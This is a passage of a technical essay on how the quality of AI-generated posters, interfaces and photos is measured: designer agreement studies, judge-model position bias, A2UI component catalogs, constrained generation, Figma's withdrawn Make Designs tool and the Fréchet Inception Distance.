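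| *TASTE: typography as style* | 0.119 | 56% |
| *TASTE: colour harmony* | 0.103 | 55% |

On every criterion, the designers agreed more than random raters would, by a margin that is modest but far too large to be luck. All five chose the same image in 17% of pairs, compared with the 6% expected from coin tosses, and they split three to two in 47%. Despite their professional training, the designers apparently didn't agree about posters much more than diners agree about sushi.

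Measured by tau, designers agreed about twice as much on text accuracy and layout accuracy as on colour harmony. TASTE suggests that typography and layout have clearer rules, but typography scores high in the table only when designers judged whether the requested words appeared correctly. When they judged typography as a matter of style, it scored near the bottom, next to colour harmony. The designers seem to have agreed more about whether an image followed instructions than about whether it looked good. The comparison isn't clean, because different designers judged the two versions of typography using different prompts, although the level of agreement on overall preference was almost the same in both groups.

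Majority cycles appeared in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and never more often than expected by chance. TASTE concludes that the designers share a weak common order and do not form factions, but low cycle rates are evidence only against three or more evenly matched factions, not against two. If three designers always preferred spare posters and two always preferred ornate ones, the three would win every vote and no cycle would appear.

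With five people per group, one unusual designer can also change the result considerably. In the group that judged the look of the images, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on each of the five criteria.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that professionals agree more about whether an output follows the prompt than about its visual appeal. Its 28 evaluators judged landing pages, apps, adverts, brand images and videos. The researchers work at Contra, whose staff also co-wrote TASTE and which supplied the designers for both projects, so this is not independent confirmation. The TASTE researchers work at companies that sell design data or tools, which benefit if existing scorers turn out to need designers' judgements.

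Hopkins and colleagues also report that agreement depends on the stage of the work. They used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.2 when five people rank at random, so its values can't be compared directly with tau. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final refinements, when evaluators checked details such as type and contrast. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models made usable pages, and the evaluators chose by personal preference.

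Some researchers argue that disagreement between designers is real taste and that averaging it away discards information. TASTE treats most of it as noise around a shared ranking. The difference matters for training models because, if designers really want different things, an average may describe a poster that few of them would choose. TASTE has no repeat judgements, but asking the same designers to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help settle the question, because noise would change between sessions and taste mostly would not.

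### What designers disagree about

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers to judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens, all written as code by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs, which gives an alpha of 0.25 (1 − 0.376 / 0.5), slightly above that of the best criterion in TASTE. The purpose of a phone screen is more obvious than that of a poster, which may explain part of the difference. Agreement reached 72% on forms but was only 54% to 57% on login pages, media players, camera screens and pages of terms and conditions.

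Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted to see every plan or support channel at once. Some found light themes legible and trustworthy, and others found dark ones premium. Designers also disagreed about large decorative images, and about whether a camera screen should have one big button or show its modes and filters. A designer could defend any of these positions to a client, which supports the view that part of the disagreement is taste. However, GPT-5 sorted the explanations into themes, and people can usually give a reason for a choice made on a whim. Peng and colleagues noticed that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding.

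The designers also marked each winner as "better" or "much better". One designer chose "much better" for 0.2% of pairs and another for 94%. When the strength of preference was included, alpha fell to 0.10. The same differences in how people use a scale affect any scheme that asks for scores instead of choices, such as Figma's marks from 1 to 4.

### Nine scorers near chance

TASTE tested how often nine existing systems picked the image that most of the five designers had picked. Six were judge models with publicly available weights and 3 to 33 billion active parameters, and three were dedicated image scorers (HPSv2.1, PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics V2). The systems scored between 0.499 and 0.543, where guessing would score 0.50.

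HPSv2.1 did best. It was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, but apparently learned little from them about what designers want from a poster. Increasing the size of the judge model Qwen3-VL from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its score only from 0.530 to 0.536. LAION-Aesthetics, which does not take the prompt as input, scored 0.411 on whether the requested text was correct, which is worse than chance.

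The test included none of the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do. On DesignPref, GPT-5 without examples matched individual designers' choices 57.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 54% on TASTE, because the designs differ and DesignPref scores a model against one person at a time, while TASTE scores it against a majority, which is usually easier to predict.

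### Position bias

Many judge models favour an image because of where it appears. TASTE measures this by showing each pair twice, in opposite orders. If a judge chooses the first image both times, its choice depends on position rather than on the images. TASTE counts such a verdict as half right, the score a guess would earn on average.

| Judge | Verdicts that followed position | Accuracy on the remaining verdicts | Overall score |
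|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 78% | 63% | 0.530 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68% | 61% | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 46% | 57% | 0.536 |

The larger models let position decide less often, but they were less accurate when they chose by content, and the two changes cancelled out. The same pattern held across all six judges. TASTE interprets this as a trade-off in which the most position-biased judges perceive content best. It seems at least as likely that those judges choose by content only on easier pairs. A judge that falls back on position unless one image is obviously better will decide only easy pairs by content, and any judge looks accurate on those. A larger model that also decides harder pairs by content will be less accurate overall on the pairs it decides this way, even if it perceives the images just as well.

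Position bias was strongest when the criterion was most abstract. The smallest Qwen model chose by position on 90% of pairs when judging colour harmony and on 53% when judging overall preference in the same group.

In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among several images for each prompt still favored the first one after meaningless codes replaced the letters A to D. It picked that image 52% of the time, against an expected 28%. In a version that kept the letters, keeping only the prompts where the model made the same choice in every order left 46% of them and more than doubled its advantage over random selection. A developer can therefore get somewhat more reliable choices by running the judge several times with the images in different orders, but many requests will be left without a usable result.

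Position can also bias the test itself. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the better item in their 250 expert-judged pairs was nearly always in slot A, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 95.6%. After they shuffled the sides, five judge models still scored 84% to 91% on visual designs and 100% on books, brands and technical items. These scores are weak evidence of how well judges would do on TASTE, because Wu and colleagues paired good work with bad, while TASTE compares four capable models answering the same brief.

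### A model trained on the designers' votes

TASTE then trains a small network on top of a fixed, existing image-and-text encoder. The best version that gave each image a separate strength, as the Bradley-Terry model does, matched the designers' majority on 58.3% of the pairs set aside for validation. A version that processed both images together reached 61.1%. A single strength per image can't capture a judgement such as "this one wins because its text is readable and the other's is not".

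They compare the 61.1% with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the majority's votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority that the designer is supposed to predict. On a three-to-two split, 60% of the designers match the majority by definition. Five designers voting at random would score 69% on this measure, while a model guessing at random would score 50%.

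A fairer comparison is with a sixth designer whose vote is not part of the majority. If votes on each pair are independent draws from a common pool of opinion, the published vote splits imply that this designer would match the majority on about 61% or 62% of pairs. The small model roughly matches that rate, and the best of the nine existing scorers is about seven points below it instead of twenty.

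The match is weaker when unanimous and split pairs are scored separately. A sixth designer should score roughly 73% on unanimous pairs and 55% on split ones, while the model scored 65% and 60%. Processing both images together improved the model's results almost entirely on the split pairs, where the designers' choices offered the least shared preference to learn from, and slightly worsened them on the unanimous ones. The 61.1% was also the best result from several versions tested on the same validation pairs, so luck probably contributed.

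We also can't tell from the data how the criteria combine. Each criterion had separate prompts, so we can't check whether the image that won on typography also won overall. A developer who wants to reward typography and colour together still has to choose the weights, as Rajasekaran did.

### Predicting one designer instead of the majority

If designers differ by taste, a model of one designer should predict that designer's choices better than a model of the whole group does. Peng and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of UIClip, a small scorer for interface designs, on each designer's 360 training pairs, and another copy on all 7,200 votes from the 20 designers. They also gave GPT-5 eight similar examples before each choice. Every figure below is the share of a designer's choices that the predictor matched.

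| Predictor | Match |
|---|---|
| Another designer | 62.4% |
| UIClip trained on that designer's votes | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 with that designer's examples | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 with no examples | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 with the group's averaged examples | 57.6% |
| UIClip trained on everyone's votes | 57.5% |

The personal version of UIClip beat the group version with a twentieth of the data, which is some evidence that designers have stable individual tastes. The advantage was small, about three more correct predictions in each designer's 120 test pairs. When the models also had to predict how strong the preference was, the group version did better, by 41% to 34%. Another designer, picked at random, predicted a designer's preferences better than any of the models did, although the result for designers covers all 600 pairs, not just the test pairs.

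Each designer took about 90 minutes to make 600 judgements. Few users of a design tool would spend that long. Peng and colleagues did not test how many judgements a personal model needs.

### Judges that matched experts on engineering sketches

The best evidence that judge models can match experts comes from engineering design. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2025) used 934 hand-drawn concepts for milk frothers, which two experts and three trained novices had rated from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The judge model received descriptions of nine sketches with both experts' scores, followed by a new sketch and its description to rate.

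The researchers compared the judge with each expert using nine statistical tests. Seven covered agreement, error size, average bias, spread of differences, rank order and overlap among the top-rated designs. The judge passed each of these if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result between the two experts. The other two tests required no significant difference from the expert's ratings and an average difference of less than one point.

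The experts agreed fairly well on uniqueness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it penalised large disagreements more than small ones. The best judge for uniqueness, built on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, passed eight or nine of the tests in every run. It did about as well as two of the novices and clearly better than the third.

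The expanded August 2026 version of *AI Judges in Design* adds a judge built on the later o3 model and a second set of sketches, which show phone holders. The results depend heavily on which expert serves as the reference. When rating the phone holders' uniqueness, the o3 judge passed an average of 8.3 tests against one expert and 3.3 against another.

The pass marks depend on how well the experts agree, so a judge can pass more easily where they disagree. Kappa between the experts was only 0.24 for the creativity of the milk frothers, so a judge needed just 0.19 to pass. The o3 judge reached 0.24 against one expert and passed seven tests. The experts agreed most on usefulness, where the same judge passed between one and four tests.

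The equivalence test is also lenient because it measures only the average difference. One novice passed it on creativity even though their ratings had no relation to the expert's (kappa −0.01). A judge that gave every sketch the expert's average score would also pass, without telling a good sketch from a bad one. Edwards and colleagues make a related point, and use nine tests because no single one is enough.

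The MIT task was also very different from TASTE's. Its sketches showed separate product ideas with written descriptions, and a judge that read only the descriptions often did as well as one that also saw the drawings, so much of the rating concerned the idea rather than its appearance. TASTE's designers chose between finished images made from the same brief, so the idea was largely fixed and they had to choose by appearance. The MIT judges were also commercial models given scored examples, while TASTE's were open-weight models given a written criterion and no examples. Nobody has yet run the same judges on both tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

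The choice of pass mark alone can determine whether a scorer counts as expert-level. In DesignPref, chance-corrected agreement between two designers was 0.248, so the 20% rule would set the pass mark at 0.198. UIClip trained on one designer's votes matches 60.2% of that designer's choices, or about 0.203 after correcting for chance. It would therefore count as expert-level on that measure, even though it mispredicts about two in five of the designer's choices.

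## Interfaces built only from approved components

When automatic scorers agree with designers only slightly more often than chance, a developer can try to build a better scorer or give the scorer less to judge. Restricting the output space, the set of outputs a system is able or allowed to produce, gives it less to judge. Ordinary code can then catch most potential problems, leaving only the rest to subjective judgment.

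In the Chrome for Developers guide's motto-and-palette app, a model returns a motto and exactly four colours for each company: one for text, one for the background and two for other elements. Code checks the length and format, and a judge model assesses whether the motto and the palette each suit the company and whether the motto is toxic. For the Moon Cafe, a cosy coffee shop for night owls, "Beans for maximum productivity" passes the length check but is too cold in tone.

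Contrast seems like something a person has to see, but code can compute it too. The standard formula comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. It gives each colour a luminance *L*, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and then takes a ratio:

contrast = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

One of the guide's faulty palettes puts #CCCCCC, a light grey, on white. CC is 204 on a scale from 0 to 255, so red, green and blue each have a value of 204/255, or 0.8. Screens don't give off light in proportion to that value, so the formula converts it to ((0.8 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, which is about 0.604. Luminance is a weighted average of the three converted values (0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green, 0.0722 for blue). All three are equal, so the luminance is also 0.604. The contrast with white is 1.05 / 0.654, or about 1.6 to 1, far below the required 4.5 to 1. The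 lightest grey that passes on white is #767676.

A palette can pass the contrast check and still be wrong for the company. Another of the guide's faulty palettes gives the café neon colours, including pure yellow and pure blue. Yellow text on that blue would have a contrast ratio of 8 to 1, so only the judge model could reject the palette.

This task is easy to check, even though four free choices of colour allow about 8 × 10^28 palettes. Every answer has the same parts in the same places, so a program can identify the text colour and the background colour. On a page that a model writes freely, the text may run across a photograph, and a program has to render the page and work out what is behind each letter before it can compute any contrast.

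### 729 million pages and 435 pairs

A component catalog is a fixed set of approved interface parts from which a model must build. It gives whole interfaces the same kind of structure. If a catalog has 30 components and a page has six slots that can each hold any component, there are 30^6, or 729 million, possible pages. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,400 years without a break.

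The same reviewer could look at all 30 components and all 435 pairs of different components (30 × 29 / 2) in just under eight hours. If order matters and a component can follow itself, there are 900 pairs, which would take about two working days. The reviewer can then forbid the bad components and pairs, and code can enforce the ban on every page.

Reviewing in advance also lets a company use better judges. Five designers can vote on each pair and discuss the ones they disagree on, which would be impractical for each page while a user waits. They will still disagree, as the designers in TASTE did, but the company needs only a house style that its own designers accept, and it has to settle each disagreement only once.

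All this assumes that the quality of a page is roughly the sum of scores for its parts and scores for its pairs. The assumption fails when three components clash even though any two of them work well together. For example, a page might be tolerable with any two of an autoplaying video, a countdown timer and a chat bubble, but unbearable with all three. Reviewers could also check groups of three, but there are 4,060 of those, and 27,405 groups of four.

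It also fails when quality depends on what the model puts into the components. A card that looked fine in review with a three-word title may look bad with a thirty-word one. Some properties belong to the page as a whole, such as whether it has a clear focal point or lets users do what they came for. A booking form with no date field is useless even if all its components match well.

The approach should therefore work best for routine interfaces, where most of the difficulty is in the individual components. Forms are an obvious candidate, and the designers in DesignPref agreed more about forms than about any other kind of screen.

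Restricting the output space can also stop a flawed proxy from selecting a bad output. In the earlier example of three posters, the neon one had the highest proxy score (0.64) and the lowest true quality (0.4). If the system can't produce it, the good poster has the highest remaining score (0.62), so even the most aggressive optimisation of the same proxy selects that poster, whose true quality is 0.9. But restriction can also exclude good outputs. If the catalog lacked the parts for the good poster, the best remaining choice would be the dull one, at 0.6.

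### How A2UI works

In December 2025, Google released A2UI, short for "Agent to UI", an open-source format that lets an AI agent assemble an interface from an application's own catalog of components. *Introducing A2UI* (2025) uses the example of booking a restaurant table. In a text chat, the user asks for a table for two, answers questions about the day and time, learns that seven o'clock is full, and has to ask what else is free. With A2UI, the agent replies with a small form with a date picker, a time selector and a submit button.

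The agent does not write code for the form. It sends a description in JSON, a text format for structured data. Slightly simplified, a description could look like this:

```
{"id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["when", "send"]}
{"id": "when", "component": "DateTimeInput", "value": {"path": "/booking/time"}}
{"id": "send", "component": "Button", "child": "send_label"}
{"id": "send_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Book a table"}
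```

Each line gives a component's type and refers to other components by ID. The first is a column that contains the time input and the button. The path in the second line is where the application stores the time the user picks. The application looks up each type in its catalog and draws its own version, so the same description can produce a different-looking button in each app. It can start drawing once the root component arrives and add the rest as it comes in.

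Google chose this design more for security and branding than for measuring quality. The agent may run on another company's server, so it would be risky for the application to execute code from it. The agent instead sends a description, which can't execute anything. The application also keeps control of the styling. The design helps quality because the app's own designers made every button on the screen.

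The protocol's specification, A2UI (2025), recommends a three-step loop. The developer puts the catalog, the format's rules and some valid examples into the model's prompt, and the model generates a description. A program then checks the description against the rules. If it finds a mistake, such as a number where a component needs text, it sends the model an error message giving the mistake's exact location, and the model tries again.

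Version 0.8 was designed around structured output, a mode in which software typically blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required format. Version 0.9 instead lets the model generate freely, then validates the result. This allows richer catalogs, but the model can now make formatting mistakes that the application has to catch. According to Google's April release announcement, *A2UI v0.9* (2026), the development kit parses, repairs and validates the model's output as it arrives. Version 0.9.1 is now in production use, and version 1.0 is a release candidate.

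Version 1.0 of A2UI adds rules about which components may contain which. *Catalogs*, part of the project's documentation, gives the example of a card that shows a flight's number and fare. Its catalog entry allows it to appear only inside a column or a list, and a validator can reject a page that puts it anywhere else. The rules don't cover which components look good together, so a designer who dislikes how a combination looks has to rule it out another way, such as through instructions in the model's prompt.

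A valid description can still produce a bad interface, such as a form that asks for the date twice or uses a slider for a phone number. The basic catalog has 18 components, including a text component that accepts any words and an image component that accepts any address. Companies can replace this catalog with their own. Developers can also add a component that displays an outside web page in a sealed frame, which A2UI suggests for older content. The frame can keep the page from interfering with the app, but the catalog cannot control how the page looks.

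A more common complaint is that catalogs are too restrictive. InfoQ's *Google Releases A2UI v0.9* (2026) cites a Reddit post warning that "every UI will become the same". *ABRA* (2026), which proposes a different way for agents to build interfaces, notes that richer interactions in catalog systems often require new components made for the task. These can be added, but the number of component pairs to review grows faster than the catalog. Going from 30 components to 60 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 1,770.

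### What a guarantee costs

Generating, checking and trying again is a version of rejection sampling. In its basic form, a program draws an output from the model, tests it, discards it if it fails and draws another. If a share *p* of outputs pass, this takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A model that gets the format right 95% of the time needs 1.05. (A2UI's loop should do somewhat better, because the model learns what was wrong with its last attempt.)

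Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, studied what happens when few outputs pass. They first defined the ideal result, which is the original model with the forbidden outputs removed and everything else left in proportion:

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

Here *a(y)* is the original probability of output *y*, *b(y)* is 1 if the output satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and *Z* is the share of the original model's outputs that pass. In the three-poster example, the original probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%. Banning the neon poster gives 50%, 50% and 0%.

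Training alone can't guarantee that a language model uses only approved components. The model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero, so a forbidden word always has some chance of appearing. Kim and colleagues also proved that, in general, no ordinary language model can match the ideal distribution exactly.

Blocking forbidden tokens during generation guarantees the constraint, but it can distort other features of the output. Suppose half of a model's pages open with a banner, and nine in ten of those go on to use a forbidden component. Out of 100 pages, rejection sampling keeps 5 with a banner and all 50 without, so about 9% of the accepted pages open with one. Blocking does not look ahead, so half of the pages still open with a banner, and most of those then continue in a way the model would rarely have chosen.

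Rejection sampling avoids the distortion but can be very slow. In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to write 30 tokens of text containing the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of its outputs did, so each success took about 435 attempts on average. The researchers' method, GUARD, first trains the model to satisfy the constraint more often and then rejects the remaining failures. It raised the share that passed to 41.6%, which cut the average to about 2.4 attempts per success. In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to continue stories that opened gloomily and end them on a very positive sentence. GUARD raised the share that passed from 0.5% to 30.6%.

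The training has a price in accuracy, and the paper's main theorem describes it:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

The left side is the KL divergence between the ideal distribution *g* and the trained model *a′*. It is the sum of two terms. The first measures the distortion that remains after filtering, where *g′* is the trained model's output with the failures removed. The second grows as the share of accepted outputs falls. The untrained model has no distortion, so its divergence comes entirely from discarded attempts and equals −log(0.0023), or about 6.1. Training reduces the total, but it took up to 800,000 samples in the first experiment and 1.5 million in the second.

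Stating the constraint in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but it made the outputs more alike. The table shows results from the "amazing" experiment; lower numbers mean more varied texts.

| How the texts were produced | Similarity of meaning | Overlap in five-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, failures rejected (ideal) | 0.365 | 0.032 |
| Trained model, failures rejected | 0.372 | 0.040 |
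| Prompted model, failures rejected | 0.488 | 0.156 |

The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the beginning of the text, and its gloomy stories turned cheerful too early. This may be a concern for A2UI, which has put the catalog and its examples into the prompt since version 0.9. Besides sharing components, interfaces might become more alike because of how the model responds to the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this, and results from two small models on short texts may not apply to interfaces.

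In the story experiment, a sentiment classifier judged whether each ending was positive, and the program accepted only endings that scored above 0.98. This guarantees that every accepted story satisfies the classifier, which is a proxy for a happy ending. A check's errors matter more when fewer outputs pass it. Here the program rejected 99.5% of outputs, which by KL divergence moves as far from the original model as picking the best of about 540 samples, so it selects quite strongly for endings that the classifier overrates.

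Rejection sampling prevents the user from ever seeing an invalid interface, but it does not guarantee that a valid one will arrive in time. InfoQ cites the software architect Brian Love, who recommends a fixed fallback for cases where validation fails.

### Figma's copied weather app

Figma had tried building from approved components a year and a half before A2UI. At its Config conference in late June 2024, it launched a limited beta of Make Designs, which turned a sentence into a draft of an app's screens. Peters, in *Figma explains how its AI tool ripped off Apple’s design*, quotes the company's description of how it worked. Figma commissioned two design systems, one for mobile and one for desktop, with hundreds of components and examples of how to put them together. The tool gave a language model descriptions of these components and examples, along with the user's request. The model picked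 components, arranged them, filled in the content and chose a theme. Amazon's Titan model then generated any images.

On 1 July, Andy Allen, who runs the app company Not Boring Software, posted a weather app that the tool had produced for him. It looked almost exactly like Apple's. "Tried three times, same results," he wrote in the post, which Gruber (2024) quotes. Gruber noticed that the copy even included Apple's unusual bars for the day's temperature range. Allen warned that designers who had used the tool could be in legal trouble without knowing it, and advised them to check their work or change it heavily.

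Allen thought Figma had trained its AI on existing apps. Figma replied that it had used off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had not trained them at all. Its chief executive, Dylan Field, said the company traced the problem to the design systems within hours of seeing the post. 404 Media's *Figma Disables AI App Design Tool After It Copied Apple’s Weather App* reports that he took the blame for pushing the team to meet the Config deadline and for not insisting on better quality checks, and that he had the tool disabled.

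Noah Levin, Figma's vice-president of product design, gave a fuller explanation later in July. The team had reviewed the two design systems carefully during development, but in the week before Config it added new components and example screens that it "simply didn't vet carefully enough". Some of these resembled real apps and appeared in response to certain requests. Figma removed those assets and began working on a better review process.

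A catalog makes this kind of fault relatively easy to find and fix, because Figma's team could look through a list of parts and remove the bad ones. If the resemblance had come from a model's training data, there might have been no single item to delete, and Figma could not have retrained GPT-4o. In the invented catalog of 30 components, deleting one removes 134 million of the 729 million possible pages, including every page where it caused a problem. But Figma's diagnosis rests on its own account. The company declined to say who had made the design systems, and no outsider appears to have inspected them.

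The catalog also explains why the fault kept coming back. When a system writes each page from scratch, many mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. One bad component in a catalog of 30 would appear on 18% of six-slot pages even if the model chose at random, and a model that chooses by relevance will use a weather component almost every time someone asks for a weather app. Field said the problem with the approach was that "variability is too low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Figma disables new AI tool that repeatedly cloned Apple’s Weather app* (2024).

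A longer review of the same kind might not have been enough. Apple's weather app is well designed, so a reviewer who checks only whether the parts look good and fit together would probably approve a copy of it. Reviewers also need to check where the parts came from. Some of the late additions were example screens, which show the model how to arrange an entire page, and a review of components and pairs would have skipped them.

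The tool returned in September 2024 as First Draft, again in limited beta. According to Peters, in *Figma’s AI-powered app generator is back after it was pulled*, users could choose from four libraries of parts, ranging from plain wireframes to more finished styles. The wireframe library largely avoids the question of taste, because users don't expect grey boxes to be beautiful or original. Figma said it had done extensive analysis and testing before the relaunch but gave no results. AppleInsider reported that Levin also hoped to connect the tool to each customer's design system, which is close to what A2UI later offered. Figma Make, which followed in 2025, lets a model write code, and Figma needed nightly human scores to track its quality.

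### Letting the model write the whole page

Google has also taken the opposite approach, in which the model writes the interface's code without a catalog. Four weeks before Google released A2UI, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which Gemini answers any request with a complete web page. Google added the system to the Gemini app and Google Search as an experiment. The model receives long instructions with examples, and can search the web and generate images. Small programs then correct common errors in the page.

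A request to explain fractals produced a page with a calculator for fractal dimension, sliders for building a Koch snowflake step by step, and a map of the Mandelbrot set that redraws a related fractal as the mouse moves. Nobody could assemble that page from A2UI's 18 basic components. A catalog could include a Mandelbrot explorer, but only if someone had thought to add one beforehand.

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like such pages. They took 100 random requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and excluded eight. For each remaining request, they prepared the generated page and four alternatives: a website built for that request by a freelance developer, who could use AI tools; the top Google search result; the model's answer as formatted text, with headings, lists and tables; and the model's answer as plain text. Two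 raters compared each pair of results.

| Generated page compared with | Preferred the generated page | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's claim that its pages are at least comparable to experts' work in half of cases comes from adding the 35.3% to the 14.7%. Each row rests on about 180 judgments, which is plenty to establish the lead over formatted text but leaves the size of the developers' lead uncertain. On a second set of requests, all for information, raters preferred the generated page to formatted text 90.5% of the time.

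The raters saw finished pages, but in actual use people may have to wait a minute or two for a page. The preferences also don't show whether people learned more about fractals from the page than they would have from the text.

Freely generated pages used to break often. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 60% of outputs had errors, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% did. With Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, the rate in the same test was zero, although the researchers say errors still occur occasionally. This weakens one argument for catalogs, since a capable model needs less help to produce a page that runs. It doesn't affect the argument about taste, because a page that runs without errors can still be ugly or look nothing like the company's other products.

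Leviathan and colleagues tried to make the pages look consistent by replacing a short passage on style in the instructions with detailed specifications of colours and fonts. The model followed them, even in the images and icons, but the specifications are only a request in a prompt, with no check afterwards. This may work nearly every time, which could be enough for a search engine's own pages, but a bank that must use approved wording and legible buttons on every screen would probably want something stricter.

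The paper describes catalog systems as a middle ground between formatted text and free generation, but the study did not include one among its alternatives. Raters' strong preference for generated pages over text therefore doesn't show whether they would also have preferred them to pages built from a good set of components. That preference probably depends on the request. A catalog has little to offer someone who wants to explore fractals, while someone booking a table for two is unlikely to wait a minute for a custom-made form.

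## Image realism measured as a statistical distance

Developers of models that make realistic photographs have an advantage over those working on posters or interfaces because they have a huge supply of real examples to compare with. A program can measure how much a set of 50,000 generated photos differs from a collection of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and a lower score means a closer match.

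### How FID works

The program first passes every image, real and generated, through Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The program then records the network's activity just before the final classification as 2,048 numbers per image. These numbers, called features, reflect visual patterns that help tell the classes apart.

The program then reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean gives the average of each feature. The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With m1 and C1 for the real images and m2 and C2 for the generated ones, the formula is

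FID = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr(C1 + C2 − 2(C1 C2)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term is the trace (Tr) of a matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, and it is zero if the two covariances are the same.

With only one feature, each covariance is just a squared standard deviation, s1² or s2². The second term becomes s1² + s2² − 2 s1 s2, so the whole formula reduces to

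(m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)²

Suppose the feature measures how furry an image looks, and real photos average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. One generator also averages 5, but its images are nearly all equally furry, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its distance is 0² + 1.5² = 2.25. Another generator makes everything slightly too furry, with an average of 6, but has the right standard deviation of 2. Its distance is 1² + 0² = 1, which is the better score. To get a good FID, a generator therefore has to match the spread of real photos as well as their average, and it can't do that by making one excellent image over and over.

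Two sets of images can have the same mean and spread but differ in other ways. If half of the real photos scored 3 for furriness and half scored 7, they would still have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images clustered around 5 could match both figures, and so have a distance of zero, while making mostly half-furry animals that don't exist. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which two pentagons of points are visibly different but have a distance of zero.

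FID also can't score a single image, because one image has no spread. Choosing the better of two images requires a metric that scores each one separately. FID is unaffected by any difference that leaves the 2,048 features unchanged, even if the difference is obvious to a person.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to improve on the Inception Score, which used the same classifier but did not compare generated images with real ones. They showed that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photos of faces. FID became the main measure of progress in image generation, and the main criticism of it before 2025 was that it could fall without the images getting better. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that in portraits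 FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, such as seat belts and bow ties, because ImageNet has classes for those but none for faces. They also generated 250,000 images for each of five datasets and drew 50,000 of them with weights chosen to lower FID. FID fell by 42% to 72%, but the selected images did not look clearly better. They still considered FID dependable for spotting failed training and following the progress of a single run.

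### Training a generator to lower the distance

By 2026, FID could show little further progress on ImageNet. A set of 50,000 real photos from the validation set scores 1.68 against the training set, and several generators scored below 1.5 even though people could still tell their images from photographs. In April, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) responded in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by training generators directly on the distance, which let them see what images from a generator with an extremely low FID look like.

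The formula is easy to use for training in principle, because a program can calculate how a small change to each image would change the distance. But a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and a training step can usually handle only about 1,000. When Yang and colleagues trained their generator using the distance computed from a single batch of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

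They solved this by estimating the distance from many images but adjusting the generator using only the newest ones. In one version, the program stores the features of the last 50,000 generated images. It adds each new batch, removes the oldest features and computes the distance for the whole store, treating the older features as fixed. This lowered FID to 0.89. Storing 500,000 worked less well (1.22) because too many of the features came from outdated versions of the generator. The version they adopted reached 0.81 by replacing the store with running averages, to which each new batch contributes 0.1%, and calculating the mean and covariance from those.

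They call the method FD-loss, and they used it to fine-tune generators that other researchers had trained. During fine-tuning, the only information about real photos comes from their mean and covariance, which the researchers compute once beforehand.

### What several feature models added

The same formula works with features from any image network, so Yang and colleagues also tried five newer ones. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, as Inception is. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2 and CLIP were trained to match images with text.

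Raw distances from different networks are not comparable, so the researchers divide each one by the distance that real validation photos get with the same network. The validation photos therefore always score 1. The researchers describe a ratio of 2 as twice as far from the training photos, but the formula gives a squared distance, so "about 1.4 times as far" would be more accurate. Their overall score, FDr⁶, is the average of the six ratios.

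The table shows results for pMF-B, a small generator that makes an image in one step. Lower is better in every column. CLIP is a useful check because none of these versions was trained on it.

| Features used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
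| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
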